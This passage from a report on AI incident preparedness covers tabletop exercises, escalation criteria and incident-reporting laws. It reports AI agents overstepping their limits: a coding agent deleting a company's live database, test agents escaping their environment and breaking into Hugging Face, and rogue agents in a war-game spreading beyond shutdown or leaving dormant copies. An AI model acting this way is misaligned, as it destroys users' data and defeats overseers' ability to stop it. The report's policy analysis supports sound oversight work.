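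The two sets of exercises also posed similar practical problems, though the causes differed. In the second turn of "Robot Insurgency", the agents have spread to so many systems that switching off one copy would achieve little. In the second turn of the European exercises, criminals can download as many copies of the open-weight model as they like. A government would need strong defences in either case. It could also arrest the criminals or cut off their money, but those measures would not affect a rogue agent unless people were helping it.

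These scenarios all differed from most of the business accidents, in which an agent damaged its own user's data. "Robot Insurgency" begins when it is far too late to end the problem by cancelling a password. In the European exercises, the model's users are criminals who want the attacks to happen, so they have no reason to stop it.

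## Exercises with companies

The officials in the American and European exercises wanted faster information from AI companies. In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had already held two exercises with technology companies on how they and the government would share information. Since then, the US Army has asked technology executives how to defend its networks against AI-driven attacks, and RAND has put players in the roles of business leaders. OpenAI has confirmed that it holds its own exercises.

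### CISA's exercises in 2024

CISA held its first exercise in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. It lasted four hours and involved more than 50 AI experts from companies, US agencies and foreign governments, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) names 13 of the companies and five government bodies, including Nvidia, OpenAI, the security firm Palo Alto Networks, the FBI and the National Security Agency.

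In the scenario, an organisation has customised an AI agent to defend its email system, and hackers find a way around it. The exercise had three modules, similar to the turns in RAND's format. In the first two, the companies and some of the government players discussed how to respond. The other government players joined only in the third, so the first group had to work with people who had not followed the incident.

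Bringing some players in late makes an exercise more realistic and takes little extra work. When an official arrives late, the companies have to decide what to tell her and who will do it, which they wouldn't need to do if everyone had heard the same briefing. Crane had to do something similar after the PocketOS deletion, when he alerted the company that hosted his data. A business could copy CISA's design by keeping whoever plays its software supplier out of the room until the other players call for help.

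In this scenario, hackers do the harm and the agent fails to stop them. Suspending the refund agent in the earlier example would stop the wrong refunds, but suspending the email agent might leave the organisation with even less protection. CISA's exercise was therefore more like a rehearsal for an ordinary hack than for an accident like those at Replit or PocketOS.

CISA did not announce the details of the incident at first, which Axios described as standard practice for tabletop exercises. It later published the scenario document. According to *AI Preparedness/Resilience* by WaterISAC, a group that shares security information among water utilities, the document gives the injects, discussion questions and desired outcomes for all three modules. WaterISAC encouraged its members to consider using it for their own exercises. The desired outcomes are especially useful because a utility can compare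 them with what its own staff said.

Participants described modest benefits. Clayton Romans, associate director of the CISA partnership that ran the exercise, told Axios that the exercise had helped CISA learn whom to contact at companies about an AI incident, and helped companies learn whom to contact in government. Kyle Wilhoit of Palo Alto Networks said it had also helped identify possible future threats.

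### Was "information sharing" too broad a question?

In *Thoughts*, Lucas, a participant, praised how CISA ran the exercise but called "information sharing" too broad a problem. Organisations hold different kinds of information and have different reasons to share it. Even the 18 organisations that Washington Technology names form 306 possible pairs of sender and recipient (18 × 17), and each pair might need to exchange several kinds of information. Lucas doubted that one set of rules could suit them all.

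Lucas also suggested that companies may already have the channels they need but consider sharing too risky. A large group can include a company's customers, suppliers and competitors, and a company willing to tell the FBI about a weakness may not want its rivals to find out. Rules on who may see a report, and which details the sender should remove first, might solve this problem, but a longer contact list would not.

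The Hugging Face break-in two years later supports the case for an exercise on a narrower question, in which participants work out how one company could check whether a stolen credential appears in another company's records without exposing the credential to anybody else. Hugging Face and OpenAI were already in contact, but only a comparison of credentials connected their investigations.

Participants also disagreed about how unusual AI incidents are. Some told Axios that a cyberattack on an AI system would require a different playbook from a typical hack. Lucas's first impression was that AI is a technique used in many fields, and that existing procedures in areas such as finance and health care could be adapted to it.

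Both views have some merit. Much of Hugging Face's response was ordinary security work, but commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack log, which was a newer kind of problem. A company could probably cover both kinds of problem by adding to its existing plan, but it would still need an exercise or a real incident to discover what to add.

### The playbook and the second exercise

CISA used the exercises to develop a playbook for cooperation on AI security incidents. The first exercise explored a problem for which no plan existed. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the second tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their operations.

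The change of players also mattered. A power company that uses an AI system knows which equipment would stop if it switched the system off. An AI developer usually doesn't know this, but may know of a fault in the model that the power company doesn't know about. A draft written mainly with AI and security companies could easily miss questions an operator needs to ask.

CISA published the playbook in January 2025, and companies follow it voluntarily. CISA's page about the exercises includes the first scenario but no after-action report or account of what the second exercise changed in the draft. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which parts of the playbook worked when players tried to use them.

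### The US Army and attacks faster than people

In April 2026, the US Army held its second tabletop exercise on AI, with executives from 14 technology companies. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* names 12 of the companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the security firm CrowdStrike. The other two asked to remain anonymous. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, designed and ran the exercise.

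The scenario is set in 2027, when a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has grown into a cyber war against US military networks. The enemy uses AI to launch repeated attacks that adapt to the Army's defences, arguably faster than human defenders can respond. The players discussed how AI agents could help and which defensive tasks might eventually need no human involvement. They also considered how to lure and manipulate the enemy's agents.

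The format was closer to a seminar than to the exercises RAND ran. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that each executive suggested ways to handle the conflict and then took questions from officers and officials. This format collects ideas quickly. But the executives did not have to deal with the consequences of a decision as the situation worsened, so the exercise provides little evidence about how they or the Army would act under pressure.

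Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said the most important lesson was that the Army must decide how much risk to accept from agents. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, asked whether the level of human involvement should depend on the situation. The Army might tolerate more risk during a conflict than in peacetime. Eubank's staff began developing a "risk continuum" that would set out when agents could have more autonomy.

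A simple calculation shows what such a policy has to weigh. Suppose an agent detects a possible attack and can disconnect the affected computer at once, or wait for a person who always judges correctly. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *h* the harm it causes per minute, *t* the minutes the person takes, and *c* the cost of disconnecting the computer by mistake. Acting at once costs less on average when

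*p* × *h* × *t* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

which is the same as

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h* × *t*)

If an attack does $2,000 of damage a minute, approval takes 15 minutes, and a mistaken disconnection costs $10,000, the agent should act alone when the attack is more than 25% likely to be real. If attacks do ten times as much damage during a war, the threshold falls to about 3%. This supports Pugh's suggestion that agents should have more freedom in a conflict.

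But a mistaken disconnection may also do more harm during a war, because soldiers may depend on the computer. If that harm also rises tenfold, the threshold returns to 25%. The Army's players talked about luring enemy agents, and an enemy could similarly stage harmless decoy attacks to make the Army's agent disconnect computers that the Army needs. If there were nine indistinguishable decoys for every real attack, the probability that any one attack is real would be 10%, and the agent should wait.

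The calculation assumes the person is always right, so it may overstate the value of human approval. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers found that people often approved dangerous commands, and a defender who has to judge hundreds of alarms in an hour might be no more reliable. It might be better to let agents act alone only when the action is easy to reverse, such as disconnecting a spare machine.

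After the exercise, the Army planned to buy some of the AI tools companies already offered and test them with two cyber defence units. Axios reported that Army Cyber Command might try new tools in cycles of 30 to 90 days. Unlike a seminar, these trials can measure false alarms and response times.

Some of the executives who advised the Army on automated defence work for companies that sell it, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that it is safe. However, Eubank told reporters that none of the 19 points he had written down was a product, and he emphasised staffing and organisation. The public accounts rely on what Army officials said afterwards, so it is unclear whether any of the executives argued against giving agents more autonomy.

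### RAND's business and civil society exercises

In RAND's "Business and Civil Society" scenario, players took the roles of business and civil society leaders and dealt with challenges created by AI, according to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026). The scenario belongs to the same series as "Robot Insurgency". Girven, a RAND researcher, reported that by October 2025 RAND had run exercises in the series 52 times using nine scenarios. These runs totaled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players in each two-hour run.

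*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) combines results from 26 games that used either this scenario or one called "Economic Crisis". RAND ran the games between April 2025 and May 2026 with participants from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that artificial general intelligence could displace whole categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. Sytsma concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government has to respond.

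The warning came up in more than one game, so it did not depend on one talkative group and is more informative than a result from a single game. But the scenarios were about economic and social disruption, so players were likely to discuss jobs anyway. The games show what worried players when they imagined very capable AI, but they cannot show how many jobs it would displace or how quickly.

The results also concern job losses, which are a different kind of risk from an agent deleting a database. Workers can lose their jobs even when AI does exactly what its owners want, so switching off a faulty agent would not help them. A company might need to prepare for both risks, but a finance clerk who notices wrong refunds faces different decisions from an executive who plans redundancies.

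*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, June 2026) comes closer to the everyday use of agents. It draws on published research, interviews and five RAND tabletop exercises, and argues that governments are unlikely to manage the risks of advanced AI in time on their own, partly because private companies do most of the development and deployment.

For smaller companies that use AI, they recommend starting with four measures:

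- An executive who is responsible for AI.
- A list of the company's AI uses.
- A quick assessment of how risky each use is.
- A procedure for people to override the AI where its actions have serious consequences.

They expect more from developers, cloud providers and companies that use AI in high-risk settings: staff dedicated to AI risk, a formal route for escalating problems, and a documented argument that each system is safe.

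The four measures would help most with slow incidents. In the refund exercise, an override procedure could let the shop revoke the agent's access as soon as the clerk saw the refunds, if the procedure named a deputy for the executive in charge. The measures would have done little at PocketOS, where the deletion was too fast for anyone to override. A list of AI uses would have included the coding agent, but probably not the access token it used.

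Cibralic and colleagues combined several kinds of evidence, and their summary does not indicate which recommendations came from the exercises. The four measures are reasonable wherever they came from, but the recommendations do not show that players who had these measures responded better than players who did not.

### What AI developers rehearse

Maria Curi reported in Axios on 9 October 2026 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies had been privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely event was a large cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Much of the planning concerned the public and political revolt that would follow. They assumed that Democrats would do well in the midterm elections and try to shut down AI quickly.

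The companies tested worst-case scenarios but focused mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives believed that regulation could not pass at the time, and wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to twelve months, but the planning exercises do not make that forecast any more likely to be right.

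An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". OpenAI does not regard the scenarios as inevitable. The statement gives no details of the scenarios, participants or results. Anthropic declined to comment, which is not evidence either way about whether it holds such exercises.

Containment exercises and political exercises train people to make different decisions. Suppose an agent leaves a test environment on a Sunday and enters a hospital's computer system. In a containment exercise, the on-call engineer decides whether to stop every test, which credentials to cancel and how to preserve the records, and someone has to reach the hospital's security staff. In a political exercise, executives decide what to tell journalists and members of Congress. A company that has practiced only the political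 response could still take hours to stop the agent.

The two kinds of preparation overlap when a company has to disclose what happened. Telling the hospital promptly helps it protect its patients and may also protect the company's reputation. But the two aims can conflict, for example if lawyers want to delay a warning until they know who is to blame. A joint exercise could reveal that conflict if both the engineers and the executives take part.

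A containment exercise before the Hugging Face break-in might have shown that OpenAI's staff had no clear rule on when to stop a test. A facilitator could have presented an alert like the one of 27 June and asked who would pause the test and how soon. OpenAI has not said whether it had rehearsed such a decision, so it may have held no exercise, or held one that missed the problem.

Containment also depends on where the harm starts. Axios described two possible scenarios, a swarm of agents escaping from a company's own tests and a criminal misusing a model that is already available. The developer can stop the tests and search its own records in the first scenario, but may control only part of what the criminal uses in the second.

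Axios described a hacker who allegedly stole the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers with the help of models including DeepSeek's, then asked Claude Code to help find places to sell it. Anthropic could have closed the hacker's account, but the hacker would still have had the data and the other models. An exercise based on this case would need to include the banks and another developer, because no single company could contain the incident.

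### Do businesses rehearse the failure of an ordinary agent?

In July 2026, RAND predicted that AI misbehaviour, ranging from minor mistakes to physical damage, would become a normal business risk. Banks and hospitals that use AI agents therefore have good reason to practise suspending them. The publicly known exercises with companies have mostly covered other topics.

| Exercise | Players | AI in the scenario | What the organisers have made public |
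|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, June 2024 | AI and security companies, and government | An email defence agent that hackers get around | The scenario and some remarks by participants |
| CISA's second exercise | AI companies and infrastructure operators | An AI security incident, without further detail | Its purpose |
| US Army, April 2026 | Executives from 14 companies, and military officials | AI used for both attack and defence | Officials' remarks to reporters |
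| RAND, April 2025 to May 2026 | People from government, business and civil society | AI that disrupts the economy and society | After-action reports |
| OpenAI's own exercises | OpenAI teams | Not stated | A short statement |

None of the public descriptions shows a company working through a mistake by an agent it uses for routine business, such as paying invoices or booking appointments. CISA's second exercise may have come closest, because its players included operators that were adding AI to their own systems.

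Businesses can base such an exercise on existing material, such as Synergetic Solutions' hotel-booking scenario or the Australian National AI Centre's guide. But the availability of this material is not evidence that anyone has used it, or that those who did were better prepared afterwards.

Banks, hospitals and shops have not published results from these exercises, but they may still hold them. Even CISA, a public agency that wanted others to learn from its work, initially withheld its scenario. A bank has stronger reasons for secrecy, because a report that nobody could suspend the bank's payments agent at weekends would worry customers and help criminals choose when to attack.

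A company could publish some results without taking that risk. It could fix a weakness before reporting it, or give its results to an industry group that combines them with other companies' results. For example, a hospital association might report how many of its members could name a person with authority to suspend an AI booking agent, without identifying those that could not.

Insurers and large customers might also learn more than the public does. Cibralic and colleagues suggest that these groups include safety criteria in their contracts and checks on suppliers. An insurer could ask when a company last practised suspending an agent and what it changed as a result. The second question matters more, because a company can hold an exercise every year without fixing the problems it reveals, such as an outdated phone list.

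## The governance gaps and the rules that address them

Most of the new laws on AI incidents apply to the companies that train the largest models. The business accidents described earlier involved people and companies that only use such models, who have few duties under these laws.

### Deciding what counts as a crisis

Officials in the European exercises debated whether a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks was a crisis, because nobody had set escalation thresholds in advance. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with loss of control. AI companies' safety frameworks differed in how they handled escalation, and there was no clear threshold for an emergency response.

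Gomez and colleagues have proposed eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. An assessor works through them in order:

1. **Cause:** AI helped to cause the incident.
2. **Scope:** Existing rules do not exclude the incident, as some do for military uses.
3. **Immediate escalation:** The incident involves help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or a developer's loss of control. It then escalates whether or not it has done any harm yet.
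4. **Pattern:** Incidents with the same root cause within a set period count as one.
5. **Severity:** The harm reaches level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-point scale.
6. **Spread:** Containing the incident requires several countries to work together.
7. **Irreversibility:** Permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. **Near miss:** A narrowly avoided incident reveals a weakness that other systems share.

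Apart from immediate escalation, an incident normally escalates only if it is both severe and international. An "alert" means that governments should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary. Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten real incidents:

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored hackers' use of Claude Code for espionage; mass production of sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; a Russian network that planted propaganda in AI training data |
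| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, the social network for agents; the agent's attack on the matplotlib maintainer |
| Discard | An alleged poison plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed; reported military use of AI to select targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The rule on patterns would have helped the European officials. Under that rule, a hundred attacks that exploit the same model would count as a single, much larger incident, even though one attack on a hospital may be routine.

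Slow growth is harder to handle because there may be no single event to assess. Gomez and colleagues suggest that governments agree on a normal level of harm and respond when it changes abnormally. If a country usually had 10 AI-driven attacks on hospitals a month and set its limit at 15, attacks growing by 40% a month from January would exceed the limit in March. But this requires a baseline, which the European officials did not have.

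The test is only a first check of the criteria. Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents themselves and had no independent standard for the right answers. Two of the results are hard to reconcile with the rules. The deepfakes and the psychological harm were both escalated, although neither scored above level 3 in any category of harm and the framework has no method for combining categories. The researchers suggest using tabletop exercises to see whether other assessors would reach the same results.

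### Who must be told, and how soon

Hugging Face investigated a break-in for days without knowing whose agents were responsible, and the Philadelphia police waited 81 days to learn that a tip was false. Officials in tabletop exercises also wanted AI companies to give them information faster.

California's law has applied since January 2026. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

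New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the usual deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, starting when the developer determines that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe so. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

Both states define a critical safety incident as one of four events:

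- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of AI conduct.
- A developer's loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

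Only the rule on deception can apply before anyone suffers harm.

According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (broadly, the most capable models) must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies sign voluntarily, sets specific deadlines for reporting: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

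The other duty, in the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It was due to take effect in August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments in July postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

| | California | New York | EU, most capable models | EU, high-risk systems |
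|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Now | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Model providers | System providers |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | No fixed number of days in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the voluntary code | 15 days |
| Shorter deadline | 24 hours if life is at risk | 24 hours if life is at risk | 2 days for critical infrastructure | 10 days for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure |

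Neither state's law covers companies that only deploy AI. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that uses, hosts or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act goes somewhat further, requiring a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system to immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. But an agent that writes code or issues refunds is not normally high-risk under the Act.

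Other laws cover some deployers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to report major computer failures, whether or not AI caused them. Gomez and colleagues cite its thresholds, which include more than 100,000 affected clients and losses above €100,000. A European bank might therefore have to report a mistake by its payments agent, while an online shop with the same fault would not.

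A deadline that starts at discovery is also of little use if the company isn't looking for incidents. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August, so a deadline of 15 days from discovery would have fallen in late August or September. New York's "reasonable belief" test makes it harder for a company to delay reporting by postponing a formal decision, but it also depends on somebody noticing the incident. The EU code deals with this better, because signatories must check police reports, news coverage, social media and incident databases for signs that their models were involved.

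The reports also differ in content. California requires the date, a short description, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The EU code also calls for the chain of events, the harm, the response and a root cause analysis, with a final report due within 60 days of resolving the incident. Investigators would learn much more from the European version, though it takes longer to prepare.

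Other companies may learn little from these reports. California and New York exempt the reports from public records laws and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. Some EU countries may also not have an authority ready to receive a report on a high-risk system. Forkast reported that only nine of the 27 EU countries had fully designated their authorities by June 2026.

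### Who may stop an agent

Players in "Robot Insurgency" wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines but doubted that the government could do so. At OpenAI, staff traced an alert to a test run and let the run continue because they had no clear rule on when to stop it.

The narrowest remedy is to revoke the agent's permissions. A deployer can do this without affecting other users of the same model, provided somebody knows which credential to cancel. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists interruptibility as one of ten principles for managing agents, but it is a scientific report and is not binding.

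*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible work on AI security, based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts. Better systems for managing agents' permissions came third in importance. Some of the researchers work for companies that could profit from the recommendations, including Irregular, which supplied the environment for Anthropic's failed tests. The researchers disclosed this, and RAND arranged a review by people without that conflict of interest.

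A company can also make the system stop the agent automatically. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends these automatic stops, or circuit-breakers, for accidents, and compares them to the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too far. In the refund exercise, the agent issued 60 wrong refunds an hour at $50 each. A limit of 20 refunds an hour would have stopped it after 20 minutes, with a loss of $1,000 instead of the scenario's $36,000. But the limit would have blocked some genuine refunds if all 40 buyers of the recalled kettle had asked for their money back within an hour, so somebody would need the authority to lift it.

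Gruetzemacher recommends escalating deliberately against an AI system that actively resists control, with officials authorising each step. The mildest steps isolate particular systems. More severe ones shut down networks and data centres, and the most extreme cut off electricity. Shutdowns on that scale could kill people who depend on medical equipment, so he also calls for investment in backup supplies of food, medicine and power.

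Some politicians have wanted to require AI developers to have a "kill switch". California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. A later draft of SB 53 would only have had developers disclose whether they could do so, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The enacted law does not list that specific disclosure among the things a developer's safety framework must cover.

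A kill switch could be valuable if many copies of a model misbehaved at once, or if a deployer could not or would not act. There are several objections to relying on it:

- It cannot reach copies of a model that people have downloaded to their own computers.
- It affects every customer. Switching off Claude Opus 4.6 after the PocketOS deletion would have interrupted other companies' work without restoring any data.
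- It is a target for attackers, as some of RAND's players pointed out about shutdown switches in machines.
- It may not end the problem. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system could leave dormant copies elsewhere, which would restart once people relaxed the controls.

These are reasons to have narrower controls as well, and the first two apply much less to revoking a single agent's credentials. The EU has the closest binding rules. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee it. Both obligations have been postponed. California and New York do not require a deployer to decide who may stop an agent.

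### Who answers for the harm

After the PocketOS deletion, the company's founder blamed Cursor and Railway, and others blamed him. In the matplotlib case, the agent's operator was anonymous, so Shambaugh did not know whom to hold responsible.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from raising the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies regardless of the size of the company or the model.

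Suppose a car-rental firm sued PocketOS in California over its lost bookings. Under AB 316, PocketOS could not argue in its defense that the agent had acted by itself, but it could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that Railway was partly at fault for the powerful token. The rental firm would still have to prove its case, and the court would have to divide responsibility among companies whose contracts may limit what they owe. AB 316 also provides no way to identify an anonymous operator.

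New York's RAISE Act gives victims no new right to sue. It also expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for an incident.

In January 2026, Singapore's government launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a voluntary guide that tries to settle responsibility before anything goes wrong. It recommends that organisations deploying agents limit what an agent can do from the start, divide responsibilities clearly internally and with suppliers, and set points at which a person must approve an action. It also covers technical controls and the duties of users.

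If PocketOS had followed this advice, it might have agreed with Railway in advance on what a token could do and who would recover deleted data. That could have shortened the argument afterwards. But a voluntary framework does not help an outsider like Shambaugh if the operator ignores it.

### Who investigates

No outsider has examined complete logs of the business accidents. Anthropic's first account of its own test incidents was also too reassuring, and the company corrected it only after further work.

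Regular audits are one remedy. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. Earlier versions of the California and New York laws also included outside audits, but California's enacted law only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final New York law omits audits.

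An annual audit can show that a company has no rule for stopping a dangerous test, ideally before an accident happens. It is less suited to reconstructing a particular accident, and an audit of Anthropic would not cover how PocketOS stored its access token.

mhsu2112, a former financial regulator, proposes investigating accidents like that one the way the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes. After a TWA airliner crashed in 1974, killing all 92 people aboard, the NTSB examined not only the actions of the pilots and air traffic controllers but also the wider system in which they worked. mhsu2112 argues that investigators who begin by looking for someone to blame tend to miss causes in that wider system.

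The proposal has three stages. First, AI companies and users would adopt common practices for reporting accidents. Regulators in particular industries could then expect independent reviews of the most serious accidents. Specialised investigators would come later, with enough expertise and independence for all sides to trust them.

Air-accident investigators have advantages that an AI investigation body would lack at first. They can compel people to provide evidence, and US law bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for witnesses to be frank. Without similar protection, a company such as PocketOS might, on its lawyers' advice, refuse to hand over its logs. Agent accidents could also become far more common than plane crashes, so investigators would have to choose which to examine.

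People inside and outside AI companies may also have evidence. California protects employees who assess the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that outside evaluators are not protected from retaliation. MultiState reports that New York dropped its whistleblower protections.

Repairs can also destroy evidence. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must tell the authorities before altering a high-risk system in ways that could affect a later inquiry into the causes of an incident. Companies could voluntarily apply the same principle by saving the agent's logs, settings and instructions before changing anything.

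### A company's own plan

The exercises with companies showed that an AI incident could raise questions that an ordinary security plan does not cover. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that includes Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published an *AI Incident Response Framework* to help with this. It adapts the usual stages of responding to a computer attack, from preparation and detection to containment and recovery, and includes playbooks for attacks such as prompt injection. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked work on such frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness.

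Playbooks for attacks are less helpful when an agent has a valid password and nobody has manipulated it. The gaps in the exercises and incidents suggest that a plan for such accidents should also contain:

- A condition for stopping the agent that staff can recognise without knowing the cause, such as 20 refunds in an hour.
- The names of two people who can revoke each credential, and a list of whatever else depends on it.
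- Contacts at the model's developer, the hosting company and any organisation whose systems the agent can reach.
- Instructions for saving evidence.
- The conditions for restarting the agent, and the name of the person who decides.

The plan should reflect what the agent can actually do. mhsu2112 proposes that banks sort agents into tiers of autonomy, inspired by the levels used for self-driving cars. PocketOS thought its assistant could act only on test systems, which would put it at Tier 3. The agent was in practice at Tier 4 or 5, because it could reach a password that also worked on live data. A plan based on what PocketOS believed would not have covered the loss of a live database.

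Restarting an agent after an incident also requires care. Gruetzemacher separates containing an incident from removing its cause, and warns that lifting the controls too early brings back the original problem. If the shop gives its refund agent a new password without finding out why the refunds were wrong, the agent may start issuing wrong refunds again.

### The PocketOS deletion under these rules

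California's law was in force when the agent deleted PocketOS's database on 24 April 2026, but it did not require anyone to report the deletion. PocketOS had no duty to report because it had not trained the model. Anthropic, which had trained it, had no duty either because nobody was hurt, the loss was far below $1 billion, and the agent had not deceived Anthropic. New York's law would not have required a report either. In Europe, a coding assistant would not normally be a high-risk system, and "serious harm to property" would poorly describe the loss of data that Railway fully recovered.

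If the rental firms and their customers had been in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation could have required a report, because it treats the accidental loss of personal data as a breach. PocketOS would have had to tell the rental firms without undue delay. Each firm would then have had 72 hours after learning of the loss to tell its regulator, unless the loss was unlikely to put customers' rights at risk. The firm's report would have described missing bookings, but might not have mentioned an agent.

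Gomez and colleagues' criteria would probably have produced an alert. The damage was limited, but other Railway customers had tokens with the same excessive power, and the near-miss rule is meant to identify shared weaknesses of this kind.

### The Hugging Face break-in under these rules

OpenAI is a frontier developer, so California's law could apply to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 if the models involved exceeded the computing threshold. Nobody was killed or injured, so only the law's rule on deception could cover the break-in.

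That rule might apply. The test measured hacking and was not designed to make agents deceive OpenAI, so the exception for tests may not cover it. But OpenAI could argue that its agents escaped the test environment by technical means without deceiving anyone at the company, or that their behaviour did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law gives no examples that would settle the question.

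If OpenAI did have to report, and the clock started on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face's credentials, the deadlines would have been:

| Rule | Deadline | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| New York, had its law been in force | 23 July | Whether the agents' conduct counts as deception |
| EU code, which OpenAI has signed | 25 July | Whether it covers a research model that was never for release |
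| California | 4 August | Whether the agents' conduct counts as deception |

The European duty is the clearest of the three because the code expressly includes cyberattacks, and because GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part, was already on the market. Under New York's test, the time limit might have started running a day earlier, when an alert led OpenAI's staff to the test runs.

OpenAI publicly announced its agents' role on 21 July, before any of these deadlines, so the rules would not have led to earlier disclosure. An earlier warning would have had to come from the signs OpenAI saw in May and June, before the break-in. Those were near misses at most, and according to Gomez and colleagues, no binding AI framework requires companies to report near misses. Under their own criteria, the incident would have been escalated as soon as OpenAI lost control of its agents, but only if somebody had recognised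 what was happening.

None of these reports would have gone to Hugging Face. The California, New York and EU rules require developers to notify public authorities, but not the organisation their agents attacked. New York's new office may pass a report to other government bodies, but the law does not provide for telling a private victim. So Hugging Face could have been left to trace the attack by itself even if OpenAI had met every deadline.

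## What tabletop exercises can and cannot show

RAND's researchers justify their exercises partly by citing Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy. His 1996 book chapter "What Can You Learn from a Game?" considers four uses of games: running experiments, teaching decision-makers, producing new ideas, and combining knowledge from different fields. According to *Parson* (2007), a blogger's summary of the chapter, he thought games unsuitable for most experiments because organisers can rarely repeat a complex game under controlled conditions. He thought their main value was in producing new ideas.

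### What exercises are good at finding

*How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* (Parson, 1996) compares exercises with computer models and expert panels. Models can produce precise answers, but their builders must choose the questions first, and models represent other people's reactions poorly. Panels that advise politicians tend to stay within their instructions, because speculation about what a particular government might do is likely to offend somebody. In an exercise, people with different knowledge have to respond to one another's decisions, which can bring out facts and conflicts that none of them would have thought to report.

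In one of Parson's examples, a military exercise about a Soviet invasion of northern Iran, a planner realised that Tehran had ten times as much jet fuel as everyone assumed, because households cooked with kerosene, which aircraft can also burn. In another exercise, in 1990, British health officials tried out a reform under which some health authorities would buy care from hospitals. The buyers ran short of money and pressed the hospitals to lower their standards. The players discovered that the new bodies would have to agree in advance on how to measure quality and who was responsible for it.

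The AI exercises produced similar results. Players in "Robot Insurgency" found that they might lack the power to shut down selected machines. In the Rocky Mountains exercise that IST's chief executive described, officials and industry leaders each expected the other to take the lead. Separate interviews could have recorded both expectations without anyone noticing that they conflicted.

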